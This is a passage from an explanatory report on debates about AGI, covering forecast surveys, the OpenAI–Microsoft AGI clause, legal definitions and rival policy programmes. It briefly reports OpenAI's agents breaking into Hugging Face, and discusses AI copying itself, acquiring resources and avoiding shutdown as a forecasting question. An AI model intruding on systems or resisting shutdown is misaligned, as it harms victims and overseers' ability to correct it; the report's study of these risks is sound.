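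Their treatment of recursive self-improvement changed more. In 2025 they rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff and saw no need to plan for a world beyond the one they described. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan regular tests of whether AI can do AI research, though they still expect open-ended work to be a serious obstacle. They also ask more of governments and other institutions. In the first essay they held that keeping control of AI did not require "drastic policy interventions", but in the later one they call for "dramatic institutional change" so that society can adapt. The second statement is much less reassuring, although it is compatible with the first because controlling AI and adapting to it are different tasks.

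Kapoor and colleagues still believe that people and organisations, more than capabilities, will set the pace, but their statement of principles no longer says how many years this will take. They now contrast themselves with two groups. The first expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Surprisingly, they place some of the AI industry's strongest critics in this group, along with many of its chief executives. The second treats existing institutions as fixed and tries to make AI fit them. When somebody predicts that AI will cure nearly all diseases, the second group replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but they also want to ask whether testing could safely be made faster.

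The comparison with electricity has two weaknesses. AI may be adopted faster, because AI agents can already do some of the work of installing and adapting software, whereas electricity couldn't redesign the factories that used it. Harm may also spread faster than benefits, because criminals don't have to wait for approval and training as hospitals do. A victim doesn't have to adopt AI to be harmed, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. This risk is one reason for Kapoor and colleagues to put so much emphasis on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from such harm.

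### Replies to the critics

A vague goal can still guide research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves compare AGI to health, another thick concept, and medicine has made enormous progress in pursuit of health. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) prefers networks of specialised systems to one general system, but still calls AGI "a useful reference point" for the breadth of ability those networks should achieve. The pursuit of generality has also been productive. Researchers once built separate programs to translate, summarise and write code, but a single language model now does all three.

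Doctors, however, measure blood pressure and survival rates rather than health as a whole, which supports the demand for specific goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that there may be a way to pursue AGI that avoids the problems they list. A vague definition of AGI does less damage in a laboratory, where researchers can work on definite problems along the way, than in a contract or a law, where someone has to decide whether that definition has been met.

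A speaker's financial interest, like Huang's in selling chips, doesn't refute a claim. Hanna and Bender earn money from their book *The AI Con*, and that is no reason to dismiss their arguments either. Self-interest is also a poor explanation for some of the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most influential researchers in the field, left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban that would destroy the most valuable plans of the companies their warnings supposedly advertise.

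Belsunces Gonçalves argues that fear of extinction draws attention away from biased algorithms, environmental damage and lost jobs. This can happen, especially in a legislature with time for only one AI bill. But many measures help with both kinds of harm. People worried about unfair hiring software and people worried about a machine seizing power both need outsiders to be able to inspect AI systems and companies to report what goes wrong. The attack on Hugging Face harmed a company and was also a warning about more capable systems. Refusing to discuss the future also has drawbacks. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and ceded the debate to the right.

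Of the critics' claims, those about what AI can do have held up worst. In June 2025 Hanna and Bender described ChatGPT as proficient only at predicting words from other words. That roughly describes how models are pretrained, but we can infer little from it about what a trained model can do. Within eighteen months, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and GPT-6 Astra had learned to play unfamiliar games. Belsunces Gonçalves's description of AGI as "almost entirely speculative" is also much harder to defend than it was in August 2025. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. She may be right about the term, but the proofs these programs helped to find are correct regardless of what the programs are called.

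Other objections do not depend on AI being weak. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not settle what AGI means, shorten a clinical trial or give the public a say in what companies build. Siddarth and colleagues argued in 2021 that pursuing autonomous systems that outperform humans tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite. That concern becomes more serious as the systems improve.

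## What researchers, forecasters and the public expect

Surveys show that experts disagree widely about AGI, though people on every side of the argument like to claim expert support. A small change in the wording of a survey question can move the expected date of human-level AI by decades.

### Two dates for almost the same event

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers given in autumn 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues.

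One group of 1,714 respondents estimated when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Another group of 774 estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which Grace and colleagues call full automation of labour. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116.

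The 69-year gap is hard to defend, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap is consistent, exceeding 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 editions too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers in 2016 gave full automation a 50% chance of happening within 122 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest several possibilities. Before giving a date for all occupations, the second group had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation seem further off than picturing an abstract list of tasks. The word "occupation" may also bring physical work to mind. Only the first group was told to assume that science would continue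 without major disruption.

Some respondents may also have estimated when machines will actually replace everyone, although both questions told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted, makes the same mistake when it states that full automation in this survey requires economic deployment.

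Even the 2047 date combines answers to two versions of the question. Half the respondents gave the probability of HLMI within set numbers of years, and the other half gave the number of years until its probability reached set levels. Even odds were 34 years away under the first method and only 17 under the second, and Grace and colleagues gave the two equal weight. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that analysts have to make judgement calls when they fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

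The survey's wording hardly changes between editions, so changes in the forecasts are more informative than any single date. The date for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, then to 2047 little more than a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those last two surveys. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* of October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon".

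### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a large American forecasting tournament (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

In April and May 2026 the panel considered a strict definition of AGI, which requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the person's cost. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, gives a median expert probability of 80% that such a system will exist before 2100, in the judgement of most panellists.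 Assuming it does, the median expert date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, and their median date is 2047.

The assumption makes the dates earlier than they would be without it. Experts see a 20% chance that the event won't happen this century, so the overall chance reaches 50% only when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That is halfway between the 50% and 75% marks, which puts the date at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

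The panellists were also forecasting one another's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to admit it has arrived should answer 2045. According to the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised an earlier report after critics objected that it had presented predictions about the panel's future opinion as probabilities of the events themselves.

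Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expect AGI much sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that their median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. To count as AGI in Metaculus's main question, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on set tests of knowledge and programming. These requirements cover far less than LEAP's definition, so much of the difference between 2033 and 2050 probably comes from how each defines AGI.

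| Forecasters | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that a system meets the strict definition | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
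| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | One system passes a fixed set of tests | About 2033 |

The move towards earlier dates hasn't been steady. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which follows individual forecasters, found only one who moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. All the forecasts in the table were made before GPT-6 Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

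### Whether scaling is enough, and whether to aim for AGI

Many researchers doubt that present methods will lead to AGI. In a survey of 475 people for a 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and only 27% agreed that existing approaches to machine learning could produce AGI. Its standard for AGI was high: AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

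These answers are better evidence about the methods of the time than about whether AGI is near, because a respondent could believe in 2025 that scaling alone would not produce AGI and still expect someone to add the missing method a year later.

The Association also asked its respondents to choose between pursuing AGI directly and designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 77% chose the second. This supports the critics who call AGI the wrong goal, but 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control the systems. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey disagreed about speed. About 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity over the next five years, 27% preferred the current speed and 38% wanted it faster. They agreed much more on safety research, which 70% wanted society to prioritise more.

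### Extremely good and extremely bad

AI Impacts also asked researchers to suppose that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave an extremely good one at least a 5% chance. Dividing researchers into optimists and pessimists therefore hides that most of them think HLMI could go very well or very badly.

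The median respondent put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. The mean was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave large numbers, with one respondent in ten saying 25% or more.

Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions:

| Probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| From future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
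| From future AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| From human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The first and last rows can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways that AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered each question, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the groups should have held similar views. The third question probably made people think of a particular story, which made the disaster easier to imagine.

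Grace and colleagues describe a related study that found a much larger effect. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put, and giving examples of very unlikely events lowered the estimates sharply. AI researchers have more practice with numbers and may be less easily swayed. Still, an answer of 5% seems to mean something like "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and putting it into a formula such as Bostrom's would treat it as more precise than it is.

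In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. But "catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so the experts could be right even if there is no chance of extinction. A $100 billion loss is only a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

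### Experts and the public

The public is less optimistic about AI than experts are. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. A year later the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel a similar question, and 58% of experts, 70% of superforecasters and 42% of the public answered positively.

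The experts' figures are almost the same in both surveys, but the public's more than doubled. Americans are unlikely to have changed their minds that much, so the two surveys probably differed in their samples or in the answers they offered. A newer Pew survey found that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Only 9% are mainly excited, and 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024 (Cross, 2026, *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey*).

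Many Americans share one of the optimists' main hopes. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, making it the most common choice. The most common fear was losing jobs to AI, at 64%. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll of more than 7,300 adults, in which people expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. Overall sentiment scored 42 out of 100.

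For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026, asking both groups mostly the same questions. Among the employees, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the employees also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

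In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree about what AI will be able to do, not about how the labour market works. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median growth rate for the American economy in 2030 was 17.1% with the staff's answers and 5.4% with the public's, which is still more than twice the usual rate.

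The answers about people's own work are hard to compare, because many Anthropic employees write software, which AI does unusually well, and few drive buses or look after patients. Both groups could be right about their own jobs. The answers about Nobel-level discoveries are easier to compare, because everyone was predicting the same event. Anthropic's staff know more than most people about what is coming, but they also chose to work there, and many stand to gain if the company's products succeed.

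### Why experts disagree with each other

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from both sides of the debate about AI risk to try to resolve their disagreement. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) summarises the project, and the full report is "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk".

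After weeks of reading and discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of nearly 20 percentage points between the groups by only about one point. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain after any evidence the participants expected to see this decade.

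The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. There were only 22 participants, so the exact figures mean little. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also stresses that some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. Part of the dispute is about speed, because people have far more time to notice and correct mistakes if the danger takes centuries to arrive.

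Field found that experts tend to fall into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other sees advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives such as self-preservation. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

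The experts who were least worried were also the least familiar with the arguments for concern. 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea in the argument about loss of control, or knew only its name. Field suggests that teaching such concepts would make the debate more productive.

The correlation may also arise because worried researchers have more reason to read about AI safety, just as people who believe in astrology are more likely to learn its vocabulary. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from Field's own fellowship programme, which could make the camps look more distinct than they are. AI Impacts' results also count against ignorance as the main explanation. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk,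 5%, as everyone else.

Researchers' expectations also differ by workplace. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier companies. Company researchers see stronger models earlier, but their shares and reputations also depend on rapid progress. Academics and safety researchers have interests too. An academic with a rival method has reason to hope that scaling fails, and a safety researcher's career depends on there being a danger to study.

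### Who answers

Survey results can depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50% for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, ten times the figure from AI Impacts. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried about the risk already. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three conferences in 2018, and those at the conference devoted to human-level AI expected it sooner than the others did. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that in an earlier survey of 170 people, AGI researchers were the most eager to reply, and only 29 respondents were among the field's 100 most cited authors.

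AI Impacts took more care than most in running its survey, writing to about 20,000 authors individually, paying those who took part, and leaving risk out of the invitation. Only 15% replied, but about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* found that highly cited authors were less likely to reply but held similar views. It therefore seems unlikely that the median was 5% because worried researchers were more likely to reply, though researchers who dislike such speculation may not have replied.

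### Whether to defer to the experts

No AI researcher has had the kind of practice with AGI that a doctor has with rashes. Most people sensibly believe a doctor who says a rash is harmless, because the doctor has seen many rashes and found out later which were dangerous. AI researchers' record on smaller questions is mixed.

Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal and 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was resolved after three years, although Alpöge guided the search. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 30% or less.

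Forecasts of ordinary progress have been more accurate, but not always. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly right on tests related to AI research. But in spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured one model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

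Sarma and colleagues mention a tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, though the evidence for it is limited. The medians fit this pattern suspiciously well. AI Impacts' 2023 date for HLMI and the LEAP experts' 2026 date for AGI were both 24 years away at the time. But readers can't correct for bias by shifting every forecast in the same direction, because the errors have gone both ways. Herbert Simon's dates were far too early, while the 2023 researchers' date for the Riemann hypothesis was too late, and adding a few decades to it would have made it worse.

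There are still reasons to pay attention to these forecasts. AI Impacts points out that people used to say nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. The survey disproved this, whether or not 5% is accurate. Governments also have to guess, because doing nothing about AGI is a bet that it will arrive late or do little harm. The average of many rough guesses is often better than a single guess, provided the errors are independent. But AI researchers read the same papers and react to the same product launches, so their errors are probably correlated.

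Superforecasters are the obvious alternative because they have a proven record, though mainly on questions answered within a year or so. Nobody knows whether their skill carries over to unprecedented events decades away.

It makes sense to defer to AI researchers about what present systems can do and which technical obstacles remain. Their disagreement about when AGI will arrive is more informative than their median forecast, and anyone making plans should allow for its arrival both in the early 2030s and after 2060. Researchers have less authority than economists on wages, and none on whether a 5% risk of extinction is worth taking, because that depends on values, on which Bostrom and Häggström, for example, differ, and not on technical expertise.

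## How these disagreements shape safety work and policy

The lack of an agreed definition of AGI causes the most trouble in contracts and laws. OpenAI and Microsoft made part of their contract depend on AGI for almost seven years, then dropped that condition. Lawmakers have mostly avoided the term. Broader disagreements about whether AGI is near and whether it would be good have led people to support policies as different as a worldwide ban and a national race to build it.

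### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft to help pay for computing. The license did not cover AGI itself, so Microsoft could make money from ordinary products but would not own a machine that could do most of the world's work. This suited OpenAI, whose Charter puts its duty to humanity first. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from the 2019 announcement to its end.

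The Charter's definition was too vague for this purpose, and the two companies had opposite interests in how to read it. OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early, because Microsoft's rights to new technology would then end. In 2023 they agreed on a test that was meant to be more concrete, which was whether OpenAI's systems could generate $100 billion in profit. That was roughly the total profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, so Microsoft would lose its rights once OpenAI could pay those investors in full. But the systems only had to be capable of generating the profit, so the companies might still have argued over a forecast.

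Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft worried that it would do so too soon, according to Fortune (2025). The article also shows how easily a definition changes in retelling. It describes OpenAI's AGI as a system that does most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human. OpenAI's Charter doesn't contain the word "cognitive", and it requires machines to outperform people. Either change could matter a great deal in a legal dispute, because adding "cognitive" removes the need for robots and accepting equal performance lowers the standard.

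The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced that October required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, but much less now depended on the verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Verification would still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights and its access to confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 anyway. Microsoft could also pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, it had to stay within limits that the companies based on computing, which they could measure, rather than on intelligence.

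The panel apparently never had to rule. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, a view supported by Greg Brockman's remark in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

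Brockman's welcome to the "AGI era" that month had no financial consequences. A year earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to ask whether it was a formal declaration of AGI. The timing may be a coincidence, since GPT-6 Astra didn't exist before the clause ended, but it still suggests treating announcements of AGI with more caution when no money or contract depends on them.

### A promise to stop competing

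OpenAI's Charter also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites this promise, along with a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

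The promise to join the leader addresses a problem created by competition. Suppose two companies are each a year from AGI, and each would like six more months for safety tests. If one stops to test, the other gets there first, so neither stops. If the company in second place has promised to join the leader, the leader can take the six months without being overtaken.

But OpenAI would find the promise hard to apply. It would have to know how close a rival was to building AGI, which the rival would probably keep secret, and judge whether the rival's values were good enough. It would also need a definition of AGI and a forecast of when it will be built. The promise would not require OpenAI to stop competing if the LEAP panel or the users of Metaculus are right about dates, because no company would then have an even chance of building AGI within two years. Nor would it if Brockman is right that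 OpenAI has already reached AGI, because no rival could then get there first.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they have solved serious safety problems well enough to proceed. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) takes this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That is a fair reading of the principles, although the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. The new wording is broader in that it allows for several companies slowing down together, but it doesn't specify what would trigger this, so it would be very hard to show that OpenAI had broken it.

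### Laws that avoid the word

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the most capable models without using the term AGI. The Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because nobody can measure "significant generality" directly, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission calls this an indication, not a strict rule.

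Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token of text. For a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴,

which is just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵. The developer then has to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also add a model that is below the threshold.

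These two models would be almost equally capable, so the line between them is arbitrary. But a developer can calculate before training which side its model will fall on, while nobody can calculate in advance whether a model will be AGI. Computing is a poor measure of ability, however. Patel and Han's small models needed far less of it when trained on better text. If large models improve similarly, increasingly capable models will fall below the threshold unless the Commission keeps lowering it.

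Companies' own safety frameworks mostly tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities instead of AGI. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI then has to put safeguards in place before release. A model could reach this level and still be unable to do most office jobs, which is why dangerous capabilities are a better trigger for safeguards than AGI. The weakness of this approach is that the company that wants to sell the model usually decides whether it has reached the level. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival's carelessness could therefore lead OpenAI to be less careful, although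 its Charter had promised to help a careful rival.

### Calling everything Super Intelligence

The United States government has changed its name for AI but kept the legal definition. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after Brockman's "AGI era", President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm alert, explains that the order does not change which technologies federal law covers, and *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the legal definition is the same as before. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, so the new name applies even to spam filters.

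The order could have larger effects later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that Trump's science adviser got 60 days to draft a new legal definition. Wiley warns that federal terms may come to differ from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes. California's governor has already ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would reserve "SI" for a language model at or near real superintelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found the same departments using both names, sometimes on the same web page.

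The confusion matters most for people who want to ban superintelligence, as Senator Bernie Sanders asked Congress to do in early December. Such a ban would outlaw spam filters if a court applied the federal government's definitions, but would not cover anything now on sale if the court read "superintelligence" in its usual sense.

### Who may certify that AGI has arrived

The history of the clause shows why a company should not be the only judge of whether its own system is AGI when money depends on the answer. A court could decide instead. In February 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked a California court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and that Microsoft's licence therefore did not cover it. He withdrew the suit that June. If the case had gone ahead, a judge would have had to choose between definitions that researchers dispute, without a statute to guide the choice.

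A panel of experts would understand the evidence better, but they would still need a definition. Even if they all accepted the same test results, members who agreed with Chen and colleagues would have certified GPT-6 Astra at once, while members who agreed with Bach would have refused. The answer would therefore depend largely on who chose the members. If a government chose them, it might prefer one answer because it wanted to win a race or avoid alarming voters.

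It is better not to make rules depend on certifying that a model is generally intelligent. A regulator can instead check how much computing a company used, and an outside evaluator can test whether a model helps people make pathogens. Officials can act on either check before superintelligence exists. If it is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, waiting to certify it before acting would be too late.

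### Four programmes

Different beliefs about AGI lead to different approaches to safety work and policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty against superintelligence, and the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, also calls for a prohibition. The US government aims for a national lead through its orders on AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, explains how to build AGI with safeguards, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 commits companies to checks on their own work. Kapoor and colleagues prioritise resilience.

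| Programme | Is AGI near? | Would it be good? | Main documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition or pause | Near enough that waiting for proof is dangerous | Not until people know how to control what follows it | The *Statement on Superintelligence*; Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty |
| National lead | Near enough to be worth racing for | Yes, if one's own country has it first | US orders of January and December 2025 |
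| Building with safeguards | Plausibly by 2030 | Yes, if developers control the risks | Shah and colleagues' paper; the Accord |
| Resilience | Matters less than how people adopt AI | Depends on institutions | Kapoor and colleagues' essay |

People who answer the two questions the same way can still support different policies. Two people may both think that AGI is near and would probably be disastrous, yet one supports a ban and the other a national race because they disagree about whether China would keep to a treaty. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to support any of the programmes for AGI's sake, though resilience would still be useful against harms from ordinary AI.

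### Prohibition

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signatories don't have to be nearly as certain of extinction as Yudkowsky and Soares are; they only have to believe that the burden of proof belongs to the builders. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak, but also Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

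The statement leaves open how anyone would recognise in advance a project that was going to produce superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would address this by limiting computing hardware. Countries would move their advanced chips into data centres that international inspectors could monitor, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of eight of the best chips of 2024 anywhere else. If each of these chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, eight would need about a century to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban research into more efficient methods, since these would let people do more with the same eight chips. They want governments to be willing to destroy a data centre in a country that defies the treaty.

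Rival powers might not agree to this, or might cheat, and a long ban would also delay any cures that only superintelligence could find. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine nobody can control is not worth having, so any government that understood the danger would want to stop out of self-interest. They have a good case that a treaty could be enforced, at least for now, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Their argument about motives is weaker. It works if governments are nearly certain of disaster, but a government that puts the risk at 5% might well prefer to gamble, especially if it expected its rival to do so.

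Some campaigners hope to start with domestic action. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders.

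Such warnings are common and may be awkward for a defendant in court, although critics have called them a form of advertising. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control of fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement. Even if the plaintiffs won, the ruling would bind only the companies they sued, and developers in other countries could carry on.

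### Building first

People can accept much of the argument that AGI could be disastrous and still want their country to build it first, if they fear a rival's AGI more than their own. In January 2025 Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", in an order that CustomsMobile reprints. In a December 2025 order, he criticized state regulation of AI as an obstacle to beating the country's adversaries, as Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* explains. The January order defines AI broadly enough to cover spam filters, so its policy doesn't depend on AGI being near. A lead in ordinary AI also has military and commercial value.

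The danger is an arms race like the one Mark Gubrud feared in 1997, in which both sides take risks that neither wanted. Altman described this problem well on his blog in April 2026, though the company he heads is trying to build AGI before its rivals. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and argued for sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring.

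Supporters of a race answer that only the country in front has time to be careful. This is true only if that country is willing to let its lead shrink while it takes precautions. A country that is nine months ahead can test a dangerous system for nine months without falling behind, but the lead doesn't make anyone safer if the country's policy is to keep all nine months.

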